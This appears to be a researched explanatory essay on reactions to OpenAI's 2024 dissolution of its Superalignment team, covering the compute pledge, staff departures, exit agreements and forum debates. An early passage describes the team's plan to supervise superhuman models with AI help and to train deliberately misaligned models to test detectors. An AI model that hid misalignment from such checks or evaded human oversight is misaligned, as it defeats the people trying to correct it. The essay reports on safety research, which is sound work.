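# How the AI safety community and journalists judged the dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment team

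## The team, the pledge and the events of May 2024

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its job was to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 with a four-year goal. It dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, the same week that the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. AI safety researchers and the journalists who cover them disagreed about what the dissolution meant. Many concluded that OpenAI had abandoned long-term safety work. Others thought the company had never been sincere about it, or that the work had moved to other teams. A few thought the work had never been worth doing.

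### What the team was for

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend. In 2023 the standard technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that this technique depends on people being able to tell good behavior from bad, which they did not expect people to do reliably with a system far more intelligent than humans. They thought such a system, a "superintelligence", could arrive within the decade and could lead to the disempowerment or even extinction of humanity.

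The team planned to hand most of the research to AI. It would build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align still stronger systems. The automated researcher would have to be trustworthy, so the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to grade, for instance by having other AI systems help with the grading. The team also needed automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model. The researchers would test those searches by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the searches detected them.

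OpenAI described the Superalignment team as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and disinformation, and the team did not handle the day-to-day safety of ChatGPT. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of the effective altruism movement, that a separate Safety Systems team dealt with problems in current models and that a policy research team worked on testing for dangerous capabilities.

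Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Leike was its head of alignment. In July 2023 Leike told Daniel Filan, host of the alignment research podcast AXRP, that the team had "about 20-ish people" (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). He guessed it would have 30 by the end of the year and thought it was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years, because most of its growth would come from AI workers. He also gave 80,000 Hours the figure of 20, and added that OpenAI had more than 100 people on alignment counting everyone working on RLHF. The share of OpenAI's alignment staff that left in 2024 therefore depends on which count is used.

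### The wording of the 20% pledge

OpenAI stated its compute pledge twice in its announcement, in different terms. In the opening lines, the company wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, writing about the problem of superintelligence alignment as a whole, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". There it also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

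The opening lines of the pledge suggest that the 20% was for the team. The later wording commits it to the alignment problem, so other teams could use some of it. OpenAI also gave no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune exclusive, cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end.

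The baseline was clearer, because Leike explained to Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to or had on order. The pledge was therefore a share of a fixed amount, whatever OpenAI bought later. Leike called it the largest single investment in alignment so far, plausibly bigger than all the others combined, and said that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train leading models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) quotes a commenter, Zack Stein-Perlman, who was puzzled that anyone thought the commitment was big, since compute use was growing exponentially and the amount might look small by 2027. Both can be right, because if OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would come to 1.25% of what the company had four years later.

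### From the board fight to the dissolution

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never returned to work and no longer helped direct the team, but according to other reports he co-led it remotely.

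Other safety staff left over the following months. William Saunders of the Superalignment team resigned in February 2024. In April OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom it accused of leaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit the same month because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

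On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jakub Pachocki, until then the research director, became chief scientist (Metz, 2024). Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned." By the next morning, Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, described questions about a gradual hollowing out of the safety team. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities.

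Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. Some accounts, including Kahn's, say he resigned that day, but he had announced it on Tuesday and his last day was Thursday. Also on Friday, Bloomberg broke the news that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024), the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. The same day, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised never to criticize the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on Saturday.

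### What the two leaders said

Almost every later judgment relies on Leike's posts, which Zvi reproduced in full. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Besides superalignment, his own team's work, he listed security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact as neglected subjects. He was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get these problems right.

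He wrote less about his own team. He said it had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", so the research was getting harder and harder. His best-known line was about the company as a whole. In recent years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He ended by asking OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and telling its employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

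That is a serious complaint from a departing executive, but it is narrower than many retellings of it. Leike gave no figures, did not mention the 20% pledge or name Altman, and did not write that OpenAI was ending alignment research. In his opening summary, Zvi nevertheless reported Leike as saying that OpenAI had dishonored its compute commitments. That charge came instead from a member of the team who spoke to the news site TechCrunch and, a few days later, from Kahn's half-dozen sources.

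In his farewell, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, the technology chief Mira Murati and Pachocki. He wrote that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. The two people who knew the team's situation best had given opposite public assessments within four days, and people disputed how much weight to give Sutskever's praise.

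### The first verdicts

Much of the early commentary came from a few outlets openly sympathetic to concerns about AI risk. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and AI, and many of its regulars believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. The EA Forum is the equivalent site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people rank AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long newsletters, cross-posted to LessWrong, that collect and judge the week's reactions. He considers human extinction a real possibility and openly sides with those working to prevent it. Future Perfect, the section of the news site Vox for which Piper and Sigal Samuel wrote, began as a project inspired by effective altruism. These writers had sources inside OpenAI and understood the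 research, but they were also the people most likely to see the loss of the team as a calamity.

Some commentators reacted before Leike explained his resignation. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), called the resignations good news, arguing that they exposed commitments like Superalignment as safety-washing, or safety work presented mainly to make a company look responsible. Samuel wrote in Vox on 17 May that OpenAI was "positively hemorrhaging" employees who cared about safety, and she attributed this to a collapse of trust in Altman. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) concluded that people who wanted to slow AI down were in retreat across the industry.

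On 20 May Zvi called the situation "quite bad". He would have accepted fallout from the board fight as an explanation for the two resignations alone, but not for the longer run of departures or the exit agreements. On 21 May Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute, and wrote that this called into question how serious the company had ever been. The next day the legal scholar Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, connected the resignations with the events of November, arguing that the board, like Leike and Kokotajlo after it, had stopped trusting the leadership.

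A smaller group was unmoved or pleased. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it absurd to treat controlling superhuman systems as urgent before anyone had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. The commenter Gallabytes thought the team's research framing was wrong and was happy to see the resources go elsewhere. Zvi, though alarmed, agreed that OpenAI's specific approach would not have worked, but he objected to the assumption that the resources would go to better safety research.

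### Four things "abandoning safety work" could mean

Someone who says OpenAI abandoned long-term safety work may mean that fewer people do it, that it gets less compute, that the people doing it have less say over the company's decisions, or that less research gets done. Each can happen without the others.

A full headcount would require knowing who worked on long-term risks before and after May 2024, and what the reassigned members went on to do. Zvi listed seven safety researchers who had left within six months and compared them with Leike's figure of about 20 for the team, which makes it look as if a third of the team had gone. But at least one of the seven, Kokotajlo, had never belonged to it. Kahn reported that about 25 members remained when OpenAI disbanded the team, so it had lost its leaders but was no smaller than when Leike described it the summer before. In August, Fortune (2024)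 reported Kokotajlo's broader estimate that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of AI had left. That is one former insider's count, and it depends on whom he included.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge would be its own allocation records, showing how much the team requested, how much it received, and how both compared with OpenAI's total compute in July 2023. Outsiders have had to rely on what staff told reporters. The dissolution made the pledge harder to check, because once the members had dispersed, no team budget remained to compare with it.

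A safety team has authority if it can delay or change a launch. It can have plenty of staff and chips and still lose every argument about a release date. Evidence of authority includes reporting lines, board seats and cases in which safety staff stopped something the product side wanted. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over the team's compute, which would mean that the team lost much of its authority in November 2023, six months before it was dissolved. Fortune (2024) reported that at the end of May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. This role did not give the committee a veto, and Altman was the executive whose decisions most needed checking.

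Research papers are public, but they appear some time after the work is done. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, and Leike wrote as he left that more was coming soon. Papers published in the summer of 2024 were therefore weak evidence of whether the work continued after May. Projects begun after the dissolution would be better evidence, provided they dealt with systems too capable for people to supervise and not only with models already on sale.

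Commentators moved between these meanings without much warning. Zvi's opening summary moves from a list of departures to a lack of resources to neglect of safety across the company, and Fortune's report on the new committee called the dissolved group "the OpenAI team focused on AI safety", although the company had others. OpenAI's answer, that the group was joining the wider research effort, covered people and projects but not compute or authority. The critics whom Axios cited argued that only a dedicated team gets the resources it needs and a part in decisions. That is a claim about how companies work, and later events at OpenAI have provided more cases to debate. In July 2026 it merged safety into research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, departed, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A month later it disputed a Financial Times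 report that it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as Constantin (2026) related in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

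## The case that OpenAI abandoned long-term safety work

Critics argued that safety staff had lost trust in Altman, that the Superalignment team never got the compute it was promised, that too many safety researchers had left, and that OpenAI had used exit agreements to stop former employees from criticizing it. The evidence on compute best supports the charge of abandonment, because it concerns resources that OpenAI withheld specifically from the team's research. The exit agreements are the best documented of the four, but OpenAI had used them since 2019, so they are not evidence that it changed course in 2024.

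### Lost trust in Altman

The argument about trust comes mainly from Samuel's *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, which Vox published on 17 May 2024. Samuel attributed Sutskever's departure to lost faith in Altman, rather than to a terrifying technical breakthrough he had seen, a popular theory on social media summed up in the meme "What did Ilya see?". One insider described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Employees had stopped believing OpenAI's statements about what it would do and what it valued. By her count, at least five safety-conscious employees besides Sutskever and Leike had quit or been pushed out since the board fight.

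Her main on-the-record source was Kokotajlo, whose words "I lost trust" Vox used in its headline. He said he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but that it slowly became clear to many of the staff that this would not happen. The other insiders spoke anonymously. Kokotajlo had worked on governance, not on the Superalignment team, so the article is better evidence of why people were leaving than of what had happened to the team's research.

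Later disclosures made the claim about trust much stronger. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, drawing on memos that Sutskever had compiled before Altman was fired. One memo opens with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behavior, the first of which is "Lying", according to Tech Brew. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes Sutskever's conclusion that such behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the confidence in Altman that Sutskever expressed in his farewell message. The New Yorker also reported that in February 2024, three months before Leike resigned, Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. Leike wrote to him, urging him not to falsely suggest that the plan had approval.

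Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief until 2024, gave similar evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims. Murati's testimony still carries some weight because she was not an ally of the safety team. Kahn's sources said she had helped decide to refuse the team's requests for compute.

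A chief executive could still fund safety research even if safety staff distrusted him. To show that OpenAI abandoned the work, the critics needed evidence of what the team asked for and what it got.

### Compute the team did not get

OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely refused the team's flex requests, although its regular budget was far below the 20% pledge. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The team still managed to publish, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. The team member who spoke to TechCrunch also said that OpenAI often turned down requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

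Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board fight of November 2023, but one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. "Abandonment" is a fair word if the five are right, because OpenAI then cut back on a team whose leader had just tried to remove the chief executive. The word fits less well if the sixth is right, since OpenAI would never have given the project the support it had announced. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

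Farrow and Marantz reported the size of the shortfall two years later. In the passage Zvi reproduces, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

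The 1–2% and 20% figures don't show that the team got a tenth or less of the compute it was promised, because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI pledged 20% of its July 2023 total, while the New Yorker's 1–2% is a share of the company's compute while the team existed. Stein-Perlman's objection about growing compute is based on this difference, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. In the example, OpenAI starts with 100 units of compute, pledges 20 of them to alignment and provides them in equal parts over four years, while its total compute doubles every year.

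| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | Compute for alignment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

Over the four years, alignment gets 20 units out of 1,500, or 1.3%. If the total tripled every year instead, alignment's share in the last year would be under 0.2%. So a company could meet the literal terms of the pledge while spending a tiny part of its compute on alignment.

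But the team existed only during the first year. If the pledged compute was spread evenly and OpenAI's total compute doubled yearly, the team should have had about 5% of the total at the start and 2.5% when the second year began. The reported 1–2% is below both figures. It would fit the pledge only if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute near the end, one of the readings Kahn's source said nobody had ever ruled out. Murati's reported answer to Leike suggests OpenAI had no such plan. If Stein-Perlman is right that the pledge was modest, keeping it would have taken relatively little of OpenAI's compute, which makes the refusals harder to excuse.

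In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honor its 20% pledge (US Senate, 2024), and OpenAI answered that it would. According to NDTV, Altman then posted that the company had committed the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". If the pledge covered the whole company, a small budget for one team does not prove that OpenAI broke it. However, Altman's statement does not contradict the reports about the Superalignment team, and OpenAI gave no figures for the other teams.

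All the sources for the amounts of compute are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one publication. But their accounts, published by three outlets over two years, agree on the main point, and Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

### Counting the departures

Zvi argued that outsiders should take notice when many of OpenAI's safety researchers leave, because leaving means giving up money and influence. But his comparison of seven departures with a team of about 20 overstates the loss, because the seven came from more than one team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* identifies Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov as members of the Superalignment team, which makes five with Sutskever, Leike and William Saunders. The other two were Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Lowe had worked closely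 with Leike, but that does not make him a member of the team. Zvi had dropped Cullen O'Keefe from an earlier version of the list because O'Keefe worked on policy and law, and a commenter objected that O'Keefe and Kokotajlo had probably been on the same team.

If five members left and about 25 remained at the end, the team had lost about one in six of its members, not one in three. OpenAI had fired two of the five, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Their firings may show how OpenAI treated its safety researchers, but neither of them chose to sacrifice a job.

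Zvi's other count was weaker evidence. He asked three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced) to name the ten past or current OpenAI employees most important to its AGI safety work. On average more than 70% of them had left, including the top five on every list, and he called this "enemy action". But because he asked about past employees too, the lists included people who had left long before, such as Dario Amodei, who was on all three and had left in 2020 to found the rival company Anthropic. One commenter asked GPT-4o the same question about AGI capabilities and found that 60% of the people it named had also left. On a list of ten, the difference between 60% and 70% is one person. The commenter still found the departures alarming, but wanted a base rate before drawing conclusions from the total.

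Kokotajlo gave a better count in August 2024, when he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left. This count is better because it follows the same group over time, whichever teams its members belonged to. The loss is about 14 out of 30, or 47%, so Fortune's "nearly half" is right, and a later EA Forum post overstated the loss as more than half. Goldman named eight of the people who had left since the spring, including John Schulman, who had taken over Leike's responsibilities only three months earlier.

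When OpenAI launched the team, it named eight researchers who were joining its existing alignment staff for the project. At least four of them (Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Collin Burns and Yuri Burda) had left the company by the end of August 2024. The sample is small, but it is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate.

Neither count explains why people left. Kokotajlo said the exits were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of them. He had left in April, before most of these departures. Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI's other researchers, so the commenter's question about base rates applies here too. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published.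 If he was right, the researchers who stayed had also lost some of their freedom, but his account is the only evidence for this. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and did not address his numbers.

### The exit agreements

The programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog the main passage of Piper's report on the non-disparagement agreements. The agreements barred former employees for life from criticizing OpenAI, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

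Piper explained on X how the threat worked. OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to part of the company's profits. When employees joined, they signed papers saying they would lose these units unless they signed a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. A general release usually only waives legal claims, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the line much thought. When they left, they found that OpenAI's version also included a promise never to disparage the company. Even if they signed, OpenAI could still stop them from selling their units, because former employees could sell only at events that OpenAI ran, and it could exclude them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the equity at stake made up 85% of his family's net worth.

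Altman apologized on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added. He said the company was already correcting its paperwork and invited worried former employees to contact him. A person close to the company had told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. If Kokotajlo was the first, OpenAI had no earlier occasion to carry out the threat, so Altman's assurance that it had never done so offered little comfort.

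On 22 May Piper published a second article, this time with leaked documents. Its opening appears in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Gizmodo concluded from the signatures on the documents that Altman had probably known about the provision. Business Insider reports that he signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, which gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. This evidence is indirect, since a chief executive can sign such papers without reading every clause. The case against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is stronger. An extract posted by the blogger Hasnain shows that Kwon told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month before. But Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that set out the sixty-day condition in plain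 language.

OpenAI later told the senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. The affair gave Samuel's sources a good reason to distrust the company's leaders, and it helps explain why so few sources in this story are named. But OpenAI used the agreements with departing staff in general, and was already using them four years before the Superalignment team existed.

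### How Zvi and Salib put the case together

Zvi's May 2024 newsletter considered two innocent explanations for Sutskever's and Leike's resignations, that they were fallout from the board fight or that Sutskever had found an exciting project and taken Leike with him. Zvi thought neither explained the rest of the evidence. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI could not afford basic research, because the company had no trouble raising money. A culture clash or a political fight seemed to him to fit the facts better. He thought letting the research go was bad even for the business. In his view, methods such as having a weaker model supervise a stronger one would fail on some distant GPT-9 but would probably help with GPT-5, so OpenAI would need them soon.

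Kokotajlo figures in most of the evidence for this case, which makes it weaker than if the evidence came from independent sources. He was the source Samuel named, one of the seven departures Zvi cited and the employee who refused to sign, and he also supplied the August headcount. This doesn't make him wrong, and he gave up a fortune to be able to speak, but only the evidence on compute comes from several people inside the team. By 2026 Zvi was making a narrower charge. He accepted that OpenAI was doing worthwhile alignment work, but saw no viable strategy for aligning superintelligent systems and believed the company had broken its commitments.

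Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that OpenAI had probably given up public safety for profit and was starting to behave like a normal company. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone worried about AI risk, because it had the strongest models to study and enormous resources, so people who left must have concluded that it no longer supported safety work. He rejected two other explanations. One was that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but Salib thought Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. The other was that OpenAI had come to believe the risk was lower. Salib replied that a company that saw its work as a threat to humanity ten months earlier would be "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team, whatever it had learned since.

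The first step is the weakest, because people leave good jobs for other reasons. O'Keefe, whose departure Salib counts as a warning sign, left to direct research at an institute for law and AI. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he evidently thought it was a better place to do the same research. That reflects badly on OpenAI but doesn't show that it had given up the work. Salib also omits OpenAI's explanation that the team's members would carry on in other groups.

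He considered whether OpenAI had been "just kidding all along about the risk stuff" but found this implausible, because companies with dangerous products normally hide the danger rather than advertise it. But OpenAI, unlike cigarette makers, had to hire people who feared the technology it was developing, and a public promise to take the danger seriously was one way to attract them.

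## Disputes on LessWrong and the EA Forum about sincerity and silence

Salib found it implausible that OpenAI had only pretended to fear catastrophe. On LessWrong, some people thought pretense was the most likely explanation, while others who were just as alarmed by the resignations disagreed. Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum also argued about how to interpret the departing researchers' silence and whether people worried about AI should still take jobs at OpenAI.

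### Safety-washing or a lost struggle

Thane Ruthenis, who had welcomed the resignations, wrote that OpenAI had made him tentatively optimistic in 2023, but that he had since concluded it would do alignment work only when this did not slow the race for more capable systems. He thought the alignment staff already had no power to change the company's direction, so their leaving did little harm and let outsiders see the situation inside the company.

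Another commenter on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* asked how Ruthenis could have been sure of this before the resignations. Ruthenis cited OpenAI's enthusiasm for selling AI, the board fight and the plans for trillions of dollars of chip production, which he thought contradicted the company's earlier statements about safety. He added that the Superalignment plan was exactly what he would expect a safety-washing company to choose. This last point is weak because Leike helped design the plan and resigned after struggling to get support for it, which someone taking part in a public relations exercise would be unlikely to do.

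A commenter replied that OpenAI was better understood as a set of factions. Sutskever, Leike and their allies wanted the Superalignment team. Altman's side may have wanted it too, or only tolerated it, perhaps for the good publicity or as part of a compromise. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it would have courted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of superalignment, and spent its money on marketing and lobbying instead of specialized policy research. On this account, the safety faction lost power because of commercial pressure and internal politics, and things could have gone differently.

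Ruthenis answered that this was basically his model as well. But if Altman's side could drive out the other faction and then cut back that faction's work, he thought it fair to treat that side's motives as OpenAI's motives and the losers as "a rounding error". On the point about policymakers, he argued that a company that expected governments to consider banning or nationalizing AGI research would want a long record of taking the danger seriously. He saw Altman's appearance before Congress, where Altman raised the dangers himself, as preparation for that possibility.

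Ruthenis's shortcut is more useful for predicting what OpenAI will do than for explaining its past. Someone deciding whether to believe the company's next promise needs to know who runs it now, and the sincerity of the people who lost the November 2023 power struggle doesn't help with that decision. But the result of that struggle can't show what OpenAI's leaders intended when they announced the team in July.

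The reports about compute fit the faction account slightly better. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board fight, which is what one would expect if Sutskever's side had just lost. If the project had been for show, the team should have been short of compute from the beginning, but only one source said it was. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that OpenAI had made a promise everyone liked and then found it painful to keep, which would require neither bad faith nor a purge. This commenter recalled hints in the reporting on the board fight that OpenAI had run very short of compute in 2023 and that the team was already not getting its quota.

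In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, the journalist Casey Newton described a pattern he thought was common in large technology companies and had watched at Meta and Google. Companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards and give their work priority for a while. Then executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding gradually shrinks. If he is right, the July 2023 announcement could have been sincere and still a poor guide to what OpenAI would do a year later.

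### Scott Aaronson's testimony

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on the Superalignment team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that in two years at the company he had not come across any "smoke-filled room" in which insiders mocked people for taking talk of safety seriously. He said the people he met were earnest about getting AI right. But he admitted that he had mostly met the safety-minded ones, and he thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives.

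Aaronson was freer to speak than most because he was a contractor with no equity and, as far as he knew, had not signed a non-disparagement agreement. But he was still working for OpenAI, and Leike and Sutskever had recruited him. His main project was watermarking, hiding a signal in ChatGPT's choice of words so that others can tell who used it. He conceded that this had never been a great fit for the Superalignment team, and most of the people he worked with to deploy it were outside the team. He was probably better placed to judge the general mood at OpenAI than the fights over compute.

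Several readers objected that nobody would have told Aaronson about such a room. John Schilling wrote that anyone who entered it would first have had to sign an agreement never to mention it. Seth Finkelstein compared Aaronson to a visitor at a Communist party congress in the 1930s who meets only sincere comrades and concludes that nobody is planning a purge. Aaronson replied that he had not ruled out the room's existence, but thought the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in building AGI that benefits humanity, though they had "wildly different ways of operationalizing what it means".

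Schilling then narrowed his charge to Altman and a cynical inner circle of unknown size. Aaronson answered that he knew most of the people who had left, had talked to many of them, and thought their view of the leaders' motives was probably closer to his own than to Schilling's. This is the most valuable part of his testimony, though secondhand, because people who had just quit had little reason to flatter the leadership in private. Sutskever's memos accused Altman of lying, which makes it harder to trust what Altman said, but someone can deceive colleagues and still believe in the company's mission.

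A commenter called hnau suggested that Aaronson may have been working on OpenAI's "science project", engineers' dismissive term for the kind of project that technology companies often keep going to placate highly valued technical staff. This objection doesn't assume that anyone was cynical. It fits what Kahn's sources said about Sutskever, whose standing had won the team its compute and who could no longer protect the team after the board fight. It fits the announcement less well, because a company humoring a senior scientist has no need to publicly promise the project a fifth of its compute or call it the company's chief basic research bet.

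Aaronson found OpenAI's critics most persuasive when they granted that most of its employees meant well but argued that this might not be enough. Another reader, MaxM, made that argument in Aaronson's comment section. MaxM wrote that OpenAI gave its staff pay packages that could make them very rich, but also made them responsible for risking that wealth if the company failed to meet its ethical goals. With these incentives, MaxM argued, no secret plotting was needed.

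### Sutskever's praise and Leike's two words

People who thought Sutskever had left in protest had to explain why his farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. When one EA Forum member pointed the statement out, another replied that such messages reveal little, because people have reasons to be nice about each other after a resignation. Someone countered that he could have said something nice without mentioning safety, and asked whether anyone thought he was lying to the public. Another suggestion was that "confident" might mean a 95% chance of safe AGI and a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

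A commenter on LessWrong distinguished keeping quiet about one's doubts from making a statement that rules them out. The commenter preferred to take Sutskever at his word in his farewell, and would have thought less of him if he hadn't meant it. Sutskever's 2023 memos suggest that this was too trusting. Either he had changed his mind about Altman within months, or he said more in his farewell than he believed.

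Leike's two-word announcement gave people less information, but some of them interpreted it well. Zvi collected the reactions from the days before Leike explained himself. John David Pressman noted that Leike hadn't written the customary compliments, and rated his concern at five or six out of ten. He guessed that OpenAI no longer took basic research seriously and had become a hostile place to do it. Arthur Breitman guessed that priorities had shifted and that teams were not getting staff or chips. He had low confidence in this guess, but thought it was close to the best an outsider could make. Leike's posts that Friday largely supported it.

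### What silence could rule out

Some people found the silence reassuring. A commenter, Mason, argued that if OpenAI were about to destroy humanity, the very intelligent people leaving it would do more than resign and post cryptic messages. Mason said they evidently thought this served them better than breaking their secrecy agreements, and considered that choice incompatible with "the idea that we're all about to die". Pressman was more worried, but also thought Leike's silence ruled out an imminent catastrophe.

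Zvi accepted part of Mason's argument. He wrote that if the researchers had thought some specific development was about to end the world, they would presumably have spoken out, unless they expected it to do no good. But his worry was that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly when the time came. Even insiders didn't know when that would be, so anyone thinking of raising the alarm had to weigh certain and very large personal losses against a danger of unknown date. He compared Mason's reasoning to asking people who fear AI why they haven't bet against the stock market.

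James Miller added that breaking an agreement might make things worse, since OpenAI could sue and the researcher would lose time and money that could have gone into safety work. Some forum members proposed guaranteeing the legal fees of anyone who spoke out. An EA Forum commenter replied that damages were the bigger financial risk, and most people could not pay them. Tristan Wegner pointed out that AI companies might also stop hiring people who worried openly about extinction.

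Some former employees had also spoken up despite the exit agreements, anonymously showing Piper what OpenAI had asked them to sign. Their disclosures were about pressure on staff rather than a dangerous new system.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about their freedom to raise concerns. Newton warned in Platformer that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories said confidentiality agreements limited what they could say. That may be true, but the New Yorker's much more detailed reporting in 2026 was also about trust and compute. So far the evidence supports Zvi's reading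 of the silence. The researchers knew a good deal that was damaging to OpenAI, but no secret about an imminent disaster has come out.

### Gwern's prediction that OpenAI would lose its lead

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Is OpenAI OK?* that OpenAI would eventually build worse products without its safety researchers, while most of the people cheering their departures assumed it would build better ones. He wrote that OpenAI had pulled ahead around 2020 with far fewer resources than Google because its researchers, several of whom worked on safety, had the taste to bet on scaling up language models just as this began to work. RLHF, which safety researchers had helped develop, later made chatbots useful enough for ChatGPT to succeed. If safety research has often improved AI capabilities, a company that drives out safety researchers is using up the "seed-corn" for its future products.

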